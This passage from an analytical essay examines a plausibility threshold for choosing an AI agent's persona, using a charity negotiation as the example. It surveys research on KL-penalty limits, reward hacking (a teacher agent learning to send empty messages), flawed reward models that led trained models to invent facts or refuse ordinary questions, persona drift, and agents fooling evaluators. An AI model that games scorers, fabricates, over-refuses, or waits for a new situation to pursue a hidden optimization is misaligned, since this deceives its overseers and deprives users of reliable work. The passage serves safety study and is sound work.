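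But training doesn't completely determine the character. Marks and colleagues describe research in which some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, moved a model's internal activity away from the region associated with the Assistant and made it behave less like the Assistant. The text of a conversation keeps changing how probable each character is, so an agent without a selector still undergoes a kind of selection that nobody controls.

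The charity could combine the approaches by running the four steps once, before any talks begin. Its developers would choose the expert negotiator, read a few hundred of that character's letters, and train a model on them. They could inspect the threshold, and no selector would run during the negotiations. However, the 1/τ bound would cover only the letters they sampled, not what the trained model writes later. The developers would also have to avoid selecting letters by how well they worked. The negotiator opens with a threat three times in ten, and the schemer six times in ten. If the developers kept only the letters that saved the most money, and six in ten of those opened with a threat, they would be training the model to open with threats as often as the schemer does.

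## Can the model's sense of what is plausible be trusted?

Whether the charity picks a character during the talks or beforehand, the threshold keeps the schemer out only because the model gives the schemer a probability of 0.04. A defender of the rule can argue that a high probability is some evidence of safety, because the characters who turn up often in human writing are mostly ones that other people have learned to live with. A critic can answer that the probability only measures how well a character fits the text so far, and that a dangerous character may fit very well. The probability also depends on how someone drew up the list of characters.

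### Where one character ends and another begins

The first section showed that splitting the expert negotiator into three variants can make the reformer win, even though the negotiator's conduct stays the same. Adding detail to a description lowers a character's probability in the same way. Suppose half of all expert negotiators prefer the telephone to letters. Adding that preference to the description cuts the probability from 0.10 to 0.05, which is just enough to qualify, and another detail of the same kind cuts it to 0.025. The careful clerk, who starts at 0.55, still qualifies after three such details but not after four, so no character qualifies if the list describes everyone in that much detail.

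This creates a conflict because an agent keeps one character through a long negotiation better when its life story singles out one person. Twenty yes-or-no details, each true of half the group, make a character about a million times less probable. The charity can avoid this by applying the threshold to the broad character and then letting the model fill in the life story at random, with common details more likely than rare ones. The agent then behaves like an ordinary draw from the broad character, so the 1/τ bound still holds. But the scorer must not choose among the life stories, since that would bring back a search over a million candidates.

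How a designer groups the characters can also determine which one wins. Suppose the designer puts the schemer and the unnamed others in one group, "unconventional bargainers". The group has a probability of exactly 0.05, so it passes. Even if the others all score 0, the group averages 7.2, which beats the negotiator's 7. An agent that acts as a typical member of the group will then play the schemer four times in five.

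A more principled method is to group characters by conduct, putting two together if they would send nearly the same letters. A preference for telephone calls would then rarely affect the grouping, and the schemer would not be grouped with characters who act very differently. The designer still has to decide how similar their conduct must be. The comparison also covers only situations that somebody thought to test, so it can miss a character who behaves well in those and badly in others.

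### The patient fraud

Suppose one in ten of the people who write like the expert negotiator is a fraud, who deals honestly until a contract is large enough to be worth stealing. Until then, the fraud and the honest negotiator send the same letters. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two characters only if one was more likely than the other to produce it, so after 500 honest letters the chance that the writer is a fraud is still 10%.

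A fraud who sometimes slips is easier to catch. If the fraud had a 1% chance of a revealing slip in each letter, 500 clean letters would bring the probability that the writer is a fraud below 0.1%. The problem is limited to characters who wait without ever slipping, but more letters of the same kind will never rule them out.

A finer list seems to help, because the fraud, with a probability of 0.01, would fail the test, while the honest negotiator, with 0.09, would pass. But the program still has to specify which of the two the model should play, and they differ only in what they would do later. Adding the word "honest" to the description may help somewhat, but it won't fully distinguish them, because frauds also call themselves honest, and novelists may describe them that way until the end of the book.

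### What an imitator cannot rule out

Perfectly patient characters are central to a theorem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) about the limits of safety through imitation. The theorem concerns the usual penalty in reward training, which is for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model that only predicts text. The hope is that if the base model imitates trustworthy people, a system that stays close to it will also stay close to them.

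An agent can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to people, without the agent being close to people, because the divergence depends on its direction. Suppose trusted negotiators never pay bribes, and an imitator gives a bribe a probability of 1 in 1,000. This mistake adds only about 0.001 per decision to the imitator's training loss, since it still gives 0.999 to what the negotiators do. An agent that always pays the bribe has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the negotiators. A limit of 7 on divergence from the imitator would therefore permit this agent.

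The theorem shows how far an agent can exploit this. It assumes that trusted people take the first actions and that an ideal Bayesian imitator learns from those actions. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could be generating the actions and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. An optimizer then takes over, with a possibly flawed utility function U and a limit on its total divergence from the imitator.

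Let E be an event that has never happened before and now happens for the first time. For any value v short of the best achievable, some policy π (a rule for choosing actions) has an expected utility above v and, with the divergence measured in bits,

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

ξ is the imitator, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The third term is K of the product of v and the probability that ξ gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. When all these programs are short, a short program can also compute a nearly optimal policy, whatever the trusted people were like.

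The proof uses the fact that any program in the imitator's collection has a modified copy that behaves like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The copy is Δ bits longer, so its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Both make the same predictions until E, so no amount of data before then can change that ratio. When E happens, programs that start optimizing hold at least about a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's probability. An agent that does what those programs predict therefore incurs a penalty of at most roughly Δ bits.

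More training data barely helps. It helps only by making events no longer new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions even after training on enormous datasets. The optimizer can also copy the imitator exactly at first and save its whole allowance for the first convenient new event.

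The result is worrying only if nearly optimal behaviour is dangerous. The team argue that it often is, because an agent that wants its reward to stay at the maximum forever has reason to take control of whatever sets the reward. The theorem also describes an ideal reasoner that no computer can run. They respond that if something goes wrong for an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, developers should be wary of systems that come closer to that ideal.

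### A teacher who learned to say nothing

To see whether real models show the same weakness, the team trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. After each student reply, another program rated how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The limit on the agent's total divergence was either 10 or 20 nats per conversation (nats are units based on the natural logarithm).

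With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student did the same, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Short turns left room for more replies, and so more reward, and the teacher even switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. Much of the divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty messages, the base model predicts another. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of its allowance to establish the same pattern and only partly succeeded.

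An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The team find it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was closer to the model than to the people whose writing the model had learned from, as the theory predicts. When the team doubled the length of the conversations without raising the allowance, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

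GPT-3.5 then compared transcripts in pairs and judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. The experiment had only seven training runs, and the team discarded one because the agent had learned too little. It also left part of the theory untested. In the proof, behavior is simple because it is optimal, but the silent teacher, which was simple and earned a high reward, was simple for a different reason.

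### Does the result reach a threshold on characters?

The threshold rule is much stricter than the limits in the experiment. With τ = 0.05, it makes no action more than 20 times as likely as under imitation, a limit of 4.3 bits, or 3 nats. A character that waits for E and then optimizes could count on passing the threshold only if Δ were 4.3 bits or less, and any program that searches for good policies is much longer than that. The theorem therefore does not show that the rule fails, as long as the agent chooses once from a list fixed in advance. But an agent that chooses again at every step is allowed another factor of 20 each time.

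The weakness behind the theorem does apply here. The bound compares the agent with the model, while the charity wants an agent that behaves like trustworthy people. Where the model is wrong about such people, the rule can multiply its error by up to 20. If real negotiators never pay bribes but the model gives bribes a probability of one in 1,000, the rule allows them in up to one in 50 cases. The model has seen enough letters to keep such errors small in familiar situations, but in a new one it has to leave many possibilities open.

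Uncertainty can also make a bad character eligible. Suppose that, halfway through the talks, AI agents take over for the supplier and make offers of a kind nobody has written about. The model can no longer predict what sort of negotiator fits this correspondence, so its probabilities move closer together: 0.35 for the clerk, 0.25 for the reformer, 0.20 for the expert negotiator, 0.15 for the schemer and 0.05 for the rest. The schemer now passes easily and wins. The rule treats a probability of 0.15 the same whether it reflects thousands of similar negotiations or none, so it protects the charity least where the charity has the least experience.

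### Asking for help instead

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which Cohen developed earlier with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It also applies a threshold, ranking its hypotheses about the trusted person by weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. Then, for each action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person what to do.

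The charity's characters can stand in for the hypotheses. With α = 0.05, the clerk, the reformer and the negotiator stay, but the schemer drops out because its 0.04 is only about 4% of the running total of 0.99. Suppose the agent can open with either a threat to walk away or a polite request. The three remaining characters would make the threat with probabilities 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30. The lowest probability is 0.02 for the threat and the negotiator's 0.70 for the polite request, so the agent threatens 2% of the time, writes politely 70% of the time and asks the charity in the remaining 28%.

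If the agent mistakenly counts the schemer as plausible, that minimum falls to 0.40, because the schemer would be polite only 40% of the time. The threat stays at 0.02, so the agent asks for help the remaining 58% of the time. Under the best-plausible-character rule, the same mistake puts the schemer in control of every negotiation. A wrongly admitted character can therefore be much more harmful under this rule than when the agent takes a minimum, which counts heavily against the rule in its simple form.

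Unlike the ordinary imitator, the pessimistic one is also guaranteed never to give an action a higher probability than the trusted person would, provided the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps. It therefore gives zero probability to anything that person would never do. A small enough α keeps the correct hypothesis in the set forever with high probability. Requests for help also become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time.

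Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator, so the team could not test it. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but hesitate to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible. The ranking does not solve the problem of splitting either. It always keeps at least one hypothesis, but three negotiators with 0.033 each would all drop out at α = 0.05.

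### Later designs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let an optimizer control the agent most of the time and use pessimism to decide when it must give up control. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, a large loss it has never experienced. As good results accumulate in familiar circumstances, the agent comes to believe the loss is very unlikely there. In a new situation it is less sure, and it could lose much more than it could gain. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor chooses the next action.

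Even a small chance of a permanent loss is enough to trigger this. With L = 1,000, a chance of about 0.2% lowers the value of a plan to −1, even if the plan would otherwise earn the full reward of 1 forever. The mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn from good strategies it would not have tried. These stretches become longer over time but start less often. The chance of starting one is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

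Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the optimizer never brings about an event that a short program can recognize unless a mentor has done so before. For the charity, this could mean that the agent never signs a contract in a new currency until an employee has. The guarantee depends on safe mentors and does not cover harms that take a long description to identify. Like the 2024 theorem, it concerns an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly.

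In another theoretical design, from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks a mentor for help whenever a situation is unlike anything it has experienced. It performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The charity could add the same test to the threshold rule. Before looking at any character's probability, the program would check whether the model has seen enough similar correspondence for the probabilities to be meaningful.

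If one model's sense of plausibility is unreliable, combining several models might help. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that draws an answer from one of several models at random, then computes the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models the user assumes are safe. After R rejections, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is then at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

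Suppose the charity uses three models and sets s to 2. If all three give a letter the same probability, the letter passes at once. If one model finds a letter fifteen times as likely as the other two do, the letter passes only 18% of the time. The algorithm discards some excellent letters along with the bad ones, and Kalai and colleagues accept this because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". They also warn that harmless models may agree so rarely that the algorithm keeps abstaining.

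A threshold on characters could use the same idea and require at least two of the three models to put a character above τ. This would protect against one model's odd estimate of the schemer, but less so against mistakes the models share, which are likely when they have learned from much the same text. Kalai and colleagues point out that some tricks for getting around safety training already work on many models.

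### Characters nobody has ever met

The least familiar situation is one in which the agent is far more capable than any person. J Bostock's essay of March 2026, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues that selecting characters must fail there, even if models do work by imitating characters. Training text contains nothing written by a superintelligent AI, and human authors wrote the lines of the superintelligent machines in novels. A developer who trains a model until it is superintelligent therefore relies on the model to extrapolate a familiar character to conditions that no character has faced.

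Bostock does not expect the extrapolation to end up where people would want. If people became much wiser, their values would change too, but through human ways of learning. Bostock sees no reason for heavy training on programming and mathematics to arrive at the same values. In the discussion below the essay, Bostock compares this to shooting a paintball at a wall in the dark. If a friend later shoots an arrow at the same wall, it will probably miss the paint.

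Several replies weaken the argument. One commenter points out that people who raised their own intelligence would have no kind, superintelligent examples to follow either, so the comparison needs to specify how people would be enhanced. Another expects the traits that training strengthens to persist as the model improves. On this view, a character that turns on people once it is powerful was flawed all along, and developers need to find the flaw earlier. Bostock's comparison also leaves out that developers are trying to steer the result, though they may do it badly.

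A more technical reply is that reinforcement learning often rewards a lucky run of steps, each of which the ordinary character would sometimes have taken, so the result is no further from that character than the amount of selection allows. The 1/τ bound relies on the same reasoning, which is reassuring only while the amount of selection is small. A threshold of 0.05 allows 4.3 bits of selection, and long training can apply far more.

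The most useful reply for the threshold rule is that nobody needs a superintelligent character at first. Characters of human ability, such as careful safety researchers, are well represented in the training text and could work on the rest of the problem. The rule is also better suited to them. If a designer added "a superintelligent negotiator" to the charity's list and the model gave it a probability of 0.06, it would pass, but that probability would be a guess, because the training text contains no letters by such a writer. The charity should leave this character off the list whatever its probability.

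One commenter thinks the essay could have made a stronger case. A benevolent character exists only as its developers' idea, and a sufficiently capable model may notice that its own situation doesn't fit that idea. In the commenter's deliberately contrived example, the developers believe the character would almost certainly never kill a million people. The model infers that thieves will probably steal it and use it to make a biological weapon, so it concludes that it cannot be that character and no longer has a reason to act like it. A milder version of this problem could affect the charity's agent, because an expert negotiator in the training text has a body, an employer and a career, which the agent lacks.

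### Can models play the characters they describe?

Even with familiar characters, the rule works as intended only if the model can predict what they would do. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Character is Destiny*, using 1,462 decisions by characters in 388 novels. A model received information about the character from the story up to that decision and chose among four options. In one example from *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean, a former convict who has become a respected mayor under a new identity, learns that a court is about to condemn an innocent man in his place. He can stay silent, help the man to flee, look for a legal loophole or give himself up, as he does in the book. The wrong options were meant to be plausible for an ordinary person, so that common sense alone would not give the answer.

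The novels were too long for most of the models, so the team supplied summaries and selected passages instead. GPT-4's results depended heavily on that material.

| What GPT-4 received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Passages found by similarity to the question | 36% |
| Description that a model wrote | 45–47% |
| Description that literary experts wrote | 55% |
| Expert description and passages | 63% |
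| The same, with passages chosen to fit the scene | 68% |
| The same, plus the character's motive | 97% |

Guessing would score 25%. Three students who read the full text before each decision got 92% right, but they covered only six novels. They scored 75% when they were given the best summaries, and GPT-4 scored 68% on the same questions. Much of the gap between people and the model therefore came from what the summaries left out. The models had more trouble with crime stories and mysteries, whose characters often act in unusual ways.

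If the charity used a model with this record, the model would get perhaps a third of the expert negotiator's important decisions wrong. The 1/τ bound would still hold, because it concerns the model's version of the negotiator, however inaccurate. But the charity's reasons for choosing the negotiator would be weaker. It may have chosen the negotiator for a reputation for keeping promises, when the model's version keeps them only two times in three. The last row of the table suggests that stating the character's motives along with the job title would partly fix this.

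Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) enlarged the collection to 2,512 decisions from 470 books in a later version of *Character is Destiny* and still found substantial room for improvement. The percentages above come from 2023 and 2024 models. Newer models may well do better, particularly since they can read a whole novel at once. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies combining personality, reasoning and memory as the main difficulty now that models write convincing dialogue.

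Choosing carefully among characters is also pointless if they all act alike. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) looked for differences in PERIL, a game of world conquest similar to Risk. From 175,000 short descriptions of people, the researchers picked 50 that varied as much as possible in traits such as strategic thinking and military experience. A language model set each player's priorities before the game, for example how strongly to prefer attacking the player with the most territory. Each tournament had 1,225 two-player games.

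The researchers turned descriptions into numerical priorities in two ways. In one, the model read a description and set the numbers directly. In the other, it answered a personality questionnaire as that person would, without knowing how the answers affected play, and a formula converted the answers into numbers. With GPT-4 and the questionnaire, players whose descriptions suggested strategic thinking did better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.40 in two tournaments. When the model set the numbers directly, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.05. Three other models mostly showed the same contrast, though it was weaker in one.

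In one questionnaire tournament, a geopolitical strategist came first and a young child laughing at a street performer came last. But someone with a fear of throwing things away also finished in the top five, and the two questionnaire tournaments' rankings agreed only weakly. The game is also a limited test, because the model set its priorities once and never chose a move. Licato and colleagues conclude that telling a model to act as a particular person may change its style without changing its decisions much.

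Moral choices can be more sensitive to the character a model plays. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* had models play people of different backgrounds and decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The models' decisions varied more from person to person than human decisions do, and political identity had the largest influence. A model can exaggerate the differences between characters in one kind of decision and nearly erase them in another. Before relying on the threshold, the charity would have to run practice negotiations with every character on its list, because excluding the schemer protects nobody if the schemer and the clerk reach the same deal in different words.

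## What does "best" measure?

Even if the model plays every character on the charity's list accurately, the rule will choose badly if the scorer ranks them badly. A scorer can rank characters by their expected results or by their traits. The charity could use a member of staff, a language model prompted for a verdict, or a reward model, which is trained on many comparisons of two answers to predict which one people would prefer. Automated scorers are cheap to run, but they make systematic mistakes that researchers have recently begun to measure.

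### Results against traits

Suppose the charity also rates its characters for honesty on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Character | Results | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 4 | 9 |
| Reformer | 6 | 8 |
| Expert negotiator | 7 | 6 |
| Ruthless schemer | 9 | 1 |

Ranking the characters by honesty exactly reverses the order. The rule would now choose the clerk at any threshold up to 0.55, and the charity's results would be 3 points lower than with the expert negotiator.

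As a compromise, the charity could add the two scores, counting each point of honesty as w points of results. Without a threshold, the schemer wins if w is below 0.4, the negotiator if it is between 0.4 and 0.5, the reformer if it is between 0.5 and 2, and the clerk if it is above 2. A weight on honesty can therefore exclude the schemer by itself, but the negotiator wins only in a narrow range. With τ at 0.05, the negotiator wins at every weight below 0.5. If the charity uses both a threshold and a weight, the schemer wins only if it sets both too low.

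An advantage of a results score is that the charity can check the forecast against the final price, while it has no similar way to check a negotiator's honesty. The drawback is that such a score favours a negotiator who collects leverage over suppliers, even though the charity never asked for leverage. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagines a list of all possible plans for something hard, such as curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources. Leverage likewise helps a negotiator do well on almost any measure of results, and repeated selection may strengthen the preference for negotiators who collect it.

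Scoring by traits avoids the problem only if the scorer judges traits rather than results. Suppose the charity asks raters to score negotiators on "good judgement", and the raters know how much each negotiator saved last year but have never read the letters. They will credit the biggest saver with the best judgement, and the schemer will come first again. A reward model trained on their ratings would reproduce this ranking. Words like "prudent" and "effective" carry the same risk, because people apply them partly based on success.

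The charity can test for this by showing the scorer the same letters twice, once with an ending where the supplier agrees and once with an ending where the supplier walks away. If the rating for judgement changes, it partly measures results. Hiding the outcomes from the scorer would help, but the scorer may still guess them from the letters and let them affect the rating.

Using language models to score traits adds another difficulty. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) discusses research in which models often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of following their instructions. Their explanations can look coherent even when the verdict is wrong. A charity that asks for an honesty score might get something closer to a politeness score, with a convincing justification.

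### How much of a high score is luck

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that the law covers. The simplest comes from ordinary noise. Suppose that each character's true merit and the scorer's error are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

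A threshold of 0.05 allows at most 20 characters. The largest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87, so the highest score averages 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64. Merit and error have equal variance, so on average each makes up half of a score. The winner's true merit therefore averages about 1.32, and error accounts for the other 1.32.

The charity will be disappointed if it expects 2.64, but its choice is still much better than a random one, which averages 0. A perfect scorer would have achieved 1.87. With three eligible characters, as in the charity's case, the winner scores 1.20 on average and has a merit of 0.60. Noisier scoring leads to worse choices. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the best of 20 scores 5.90 but has a merit of only 0.59.

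If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, a longer list is always better. The best-scoring of a million candidates would have an average merit of 3.44. But a longer list is not always better if errors are occasionally huge. Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 99 characters in 100 but overrates the other one by anything from a hundred to a million points, regardless of merit. Whenever the list includes any overrated characters, one of them wins, and on average its merit is no higher than that of a character picked at random.

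| Characters compared | Winner's merit, normal errors | Winner's merit, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | about 0 |

A list of 20 has an 18% chance of including an overrated character, a list of 100 has a 63% chance, and a list of 1,000 almost certainly includes one. Twenty is close to the best length here, but if the scorer overrated one character in ten, the best length would be about five.

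Normally distributed errors can also cause trouble if they are larger for bad candidates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes this for right and wrong answers. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong ones are more spread out, picking the top-scoring answer helps at first and then hurts as the number of candidates grows. Suppose honest characters score 6 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and dishonest ones 4 with a standard deviation of 2. With ten of each, the best honest score averages 7.5 and the best dishonest one 7.1. The two averages are equal with 27 of each, and beyond that the dishonest one is higher. If the dishonest characters' standard deviation is 1.5, the averages don't become equal until there are nearly 20,000 of each.

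The schemer may well fit this pattern, because a bluff can succeed spectacularly or ruin the talks, so its results are hard to forecast. A scorer's overall accuracy may not reveal the danger. In the simulations in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), selection could eventually become worse than choosing at random when errors were largest for the worst options. One scorer ranked about 83% of pairs correctly but still failed when it had many options to choose from.

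### Why heavy tails defeat the usual penalty

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Developers usually use a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If error in the reward produces the tail, these policies may be no better than the original model.

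For example, suppose that scores start at 1 and that the chance of a score above t is 1/t². The average score is 2, and a score above a million occurs once in a trillion attempts. An agent that produces such scores once in 100,000 attempts, and otherwise imitates, averages about 22. Its KL divergence from imitation is about 0.00015 nats, because the divergence is an average and the agent almost always imitates.

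With this agent, a score above a million is ten million times as likely as before. At τ = 0.05, the 1/τ bound limits any such increase to a factor of 20, so no agent can raise the average above about 9. This is an advantage of the threshold rule over a KL penalty, though quantilizers share it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limits on Rényi divergence above order 1 also prevent unlimited gains for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. They tested this by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with the original sign restored, which keeps the ranking of the answers but makes extreme rewards enormous. Under the KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then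 collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two scores closer together.

If each character had a single score, stretching the scores in this way would not change which character the charity chose. But the charity averages each character's scores over many possible negotiations, and one absurd forecast can dominate an average. If a scorer wrongly gives one negotiation in a hundred a million points, that character's average rises by about 10,000. The charity could compare medians instead, but it would then have to check separately for rare disasters, which a median also hides.

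It is unclear how often real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed when one model rated text written by a language model, and when the other rated random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings that the first model would reward unusually highly. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by 0.026 but, because the string was so improbable, would have required about 13 nats of divergence. Their reassuring theorems about light-tailed errors assume that the error is independent of true quality, which they doubt holds in practice. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. By that reasoning, a charity that counts pounds saved is at greater risk than one that uses a scale from 0 to 10.

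### Tests against learned judges

Researchers knew by 2023 that drawing more answers helps only up to a point. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an early experiment in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong and quality fell once the scorer chose among more than 16 answers. Newer experiments clarify when this happens.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treated the verdicts of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth. They trained much smaller scorers on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then had each scorer pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest quality a scorer reached, as judged by the large model, grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range of comparisons,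 that square root grows by only 40%, so more data brings diminishing gains.

Their theory also limits how much an agent can gain by choosing from a short list. If true merits are normally distributed, an agent with a KL divergence of K from the base distribution can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. At τ = 0.05, K is at most 3.0, so even a perfect scorer can gain no more than about 2.4 standard deviations. But a short list needs little data. Comparing every pair among 20 characters takes 190 comparisons, which the charity's own staff could make in a few days without an automated scorer.

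Choosing from a short list can still do harm if the scorer is bad. Gui and colleagues studied 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using 32 existing answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were of at least average quality. The six exceptions were all in programming. In three of them, selection was harmful from the start, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 percentage points. The smallest of these losses came from a model with 340 billion parameters, so even a very large scorer can fail. A fourth scorer did best when choosing between two programs.

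The effect of selection depends on whether the scorer overrates rare options or common ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares the two cases in a small model with exact calculations. When the scorer overrated rare, bad outputs, selection raised the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10 as the number of draws grew. When the scorer overrated an output that was already common, selection did harm from the start. A plausibility threshold helps only when the overrated options are rare, so τ = 0.05 does not protect the charity if its scorer overrates the reformer.

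The practical remedy is to test the scorer on each kind of task before relying on it. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled answers to decide how many candidates each scorer should compare, and the other half to check the decision. In the six bad combinations, this improved results by about 9 percentage points over always choosing from 32 candidates. The charity could score some past negotiations whose consequences it knows, and look closely at the highest-scoring ones.

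### Style, confidence and flattery

Two scorers with the same overall accuracy can favour very different characters. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on the same data and compared their scores with those of two larger ones. When small models trained on 5,000 comparisons chose the best of 64 answers, 42% of the gain in score did not appear in the larger models' scores. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

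The team then used two of the small reward models, each about 80% accurate, to train other language models. Neither reward model could verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and the language models trained with it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in response to 97% to 100% of test questions. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence. The language models trained with it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

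The threshold rule involves no such training, so a character cannot learn to exploit a scorer's weaknesses over thousands of attempts, but its existing habits may already exploit them. A scorer that rewards confident details would give a higher score to a negotiator who quotes exact figures from rival offers, whether or not the offers exist. A scorer that rewards signs of diligence might give a higher score to a clerk who promises to look into everything and never names a price.

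Other work has found more preferences of this kind. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), language-model judges chose the more assertive answer in 64.9% of the comparisons where that trait applied. The figures were similar for elaboration (64.7%) and friendliness (64.3%), and lower for verbosity (58.7%). These correlations don't prove bias, because good answers may also be more assertive and elaborate, but a scorer that relies on these traits can mistake style for quality. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) examines more deliberate persuasion, including flattery, appeals to pity and claims of authority. An honest expert and a schemer might both mention twenty years' experience in a letter, so a scorer can't tell them apart by that claim alone.

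Wang and colleagues found that reward models overrated answers from their own model family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but this didn't give those answers a greater advantage as selection became stronger. If a charity uses one model both to play all the characters and to score them, a fixed bonus would raise every score equally and leave the order unchanged.

The team also tested random audits during training. In each audit, the better judges replaced the flawed score and penalized answers that had exploited it. Making audits ten times as frequent, while keeping the expected penalty the same, raised the trained model's win rate over the original by about 4 percentage points. Rare audits with severe penalties barely helped. For the charity, this suggests having someone check a random sample of the scorer's verdicts every week instead of holding one large review after something has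 gone wrong.

### Turner's argument against optimizing a verdict

A scorer's mistakes do more harm when an agent looks for them. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent that aims for a high score will look for them. He imagines two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child becomes cleverer, he notices flaws in his mother's judgement and finds plans that earn a high rating without any work. The first child has no reason to look for such plans.

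According to this argument, a better evaluator does not solve the problem, because an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest rating is also searching for plans that fool the evaluator. Turner thought it very unlikely that anyone would train an evaluator that an agent of comparable intelligence could not fool. He proposed building agents that value the intended outcome directly.

A defender of the threshold rule can reply that its search is far too small to cause this problem. The scorer compares at most 20 characters, and the model proposed them because they fit the situation, without regard to how they would score. Turner's account supports this reply. In Turner's sense, someone who thinks of five plans for the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is not optimizing an evaluator's verdict, and Turner expected the problem to be fairly mild when an agent has only a few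 possible actions.

One critic of Turner's argument said that a short list of plans isn't safe in itself, because its safety depends on where the plans came from. The critic thought plans close to ones people had already tried would be significantly safer for a while, but expected people to want novel plans eventually. Plausibility gives the threshold rule some of that safety in familiar negotiations, but much less in new ones. The critic also pointed out that training an agent to value the right thing can fail too, if the training rewards something slightly different.

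A short list can also contain a character who is trying to fool the scorer. Even if the selection procedure does not search for flattering letters, a manipulative character writes them, and the scorer reads them. This is a reason to judge characters by what they do to suppliers as well as what they say about themselves.

The reply also fails if the charity uses the scorer to choose among letters as well as characters. If the agent drafts 1,000 letters for each of 20 characters and sends the highest-scoring one, the scorer compares 20,000 candidates, and the winning letter may be one that its character would almost never write. To keep the search small, the charity should score each character on a few randomly drawn letters, then send the next letter that the highest-scoring character writes.

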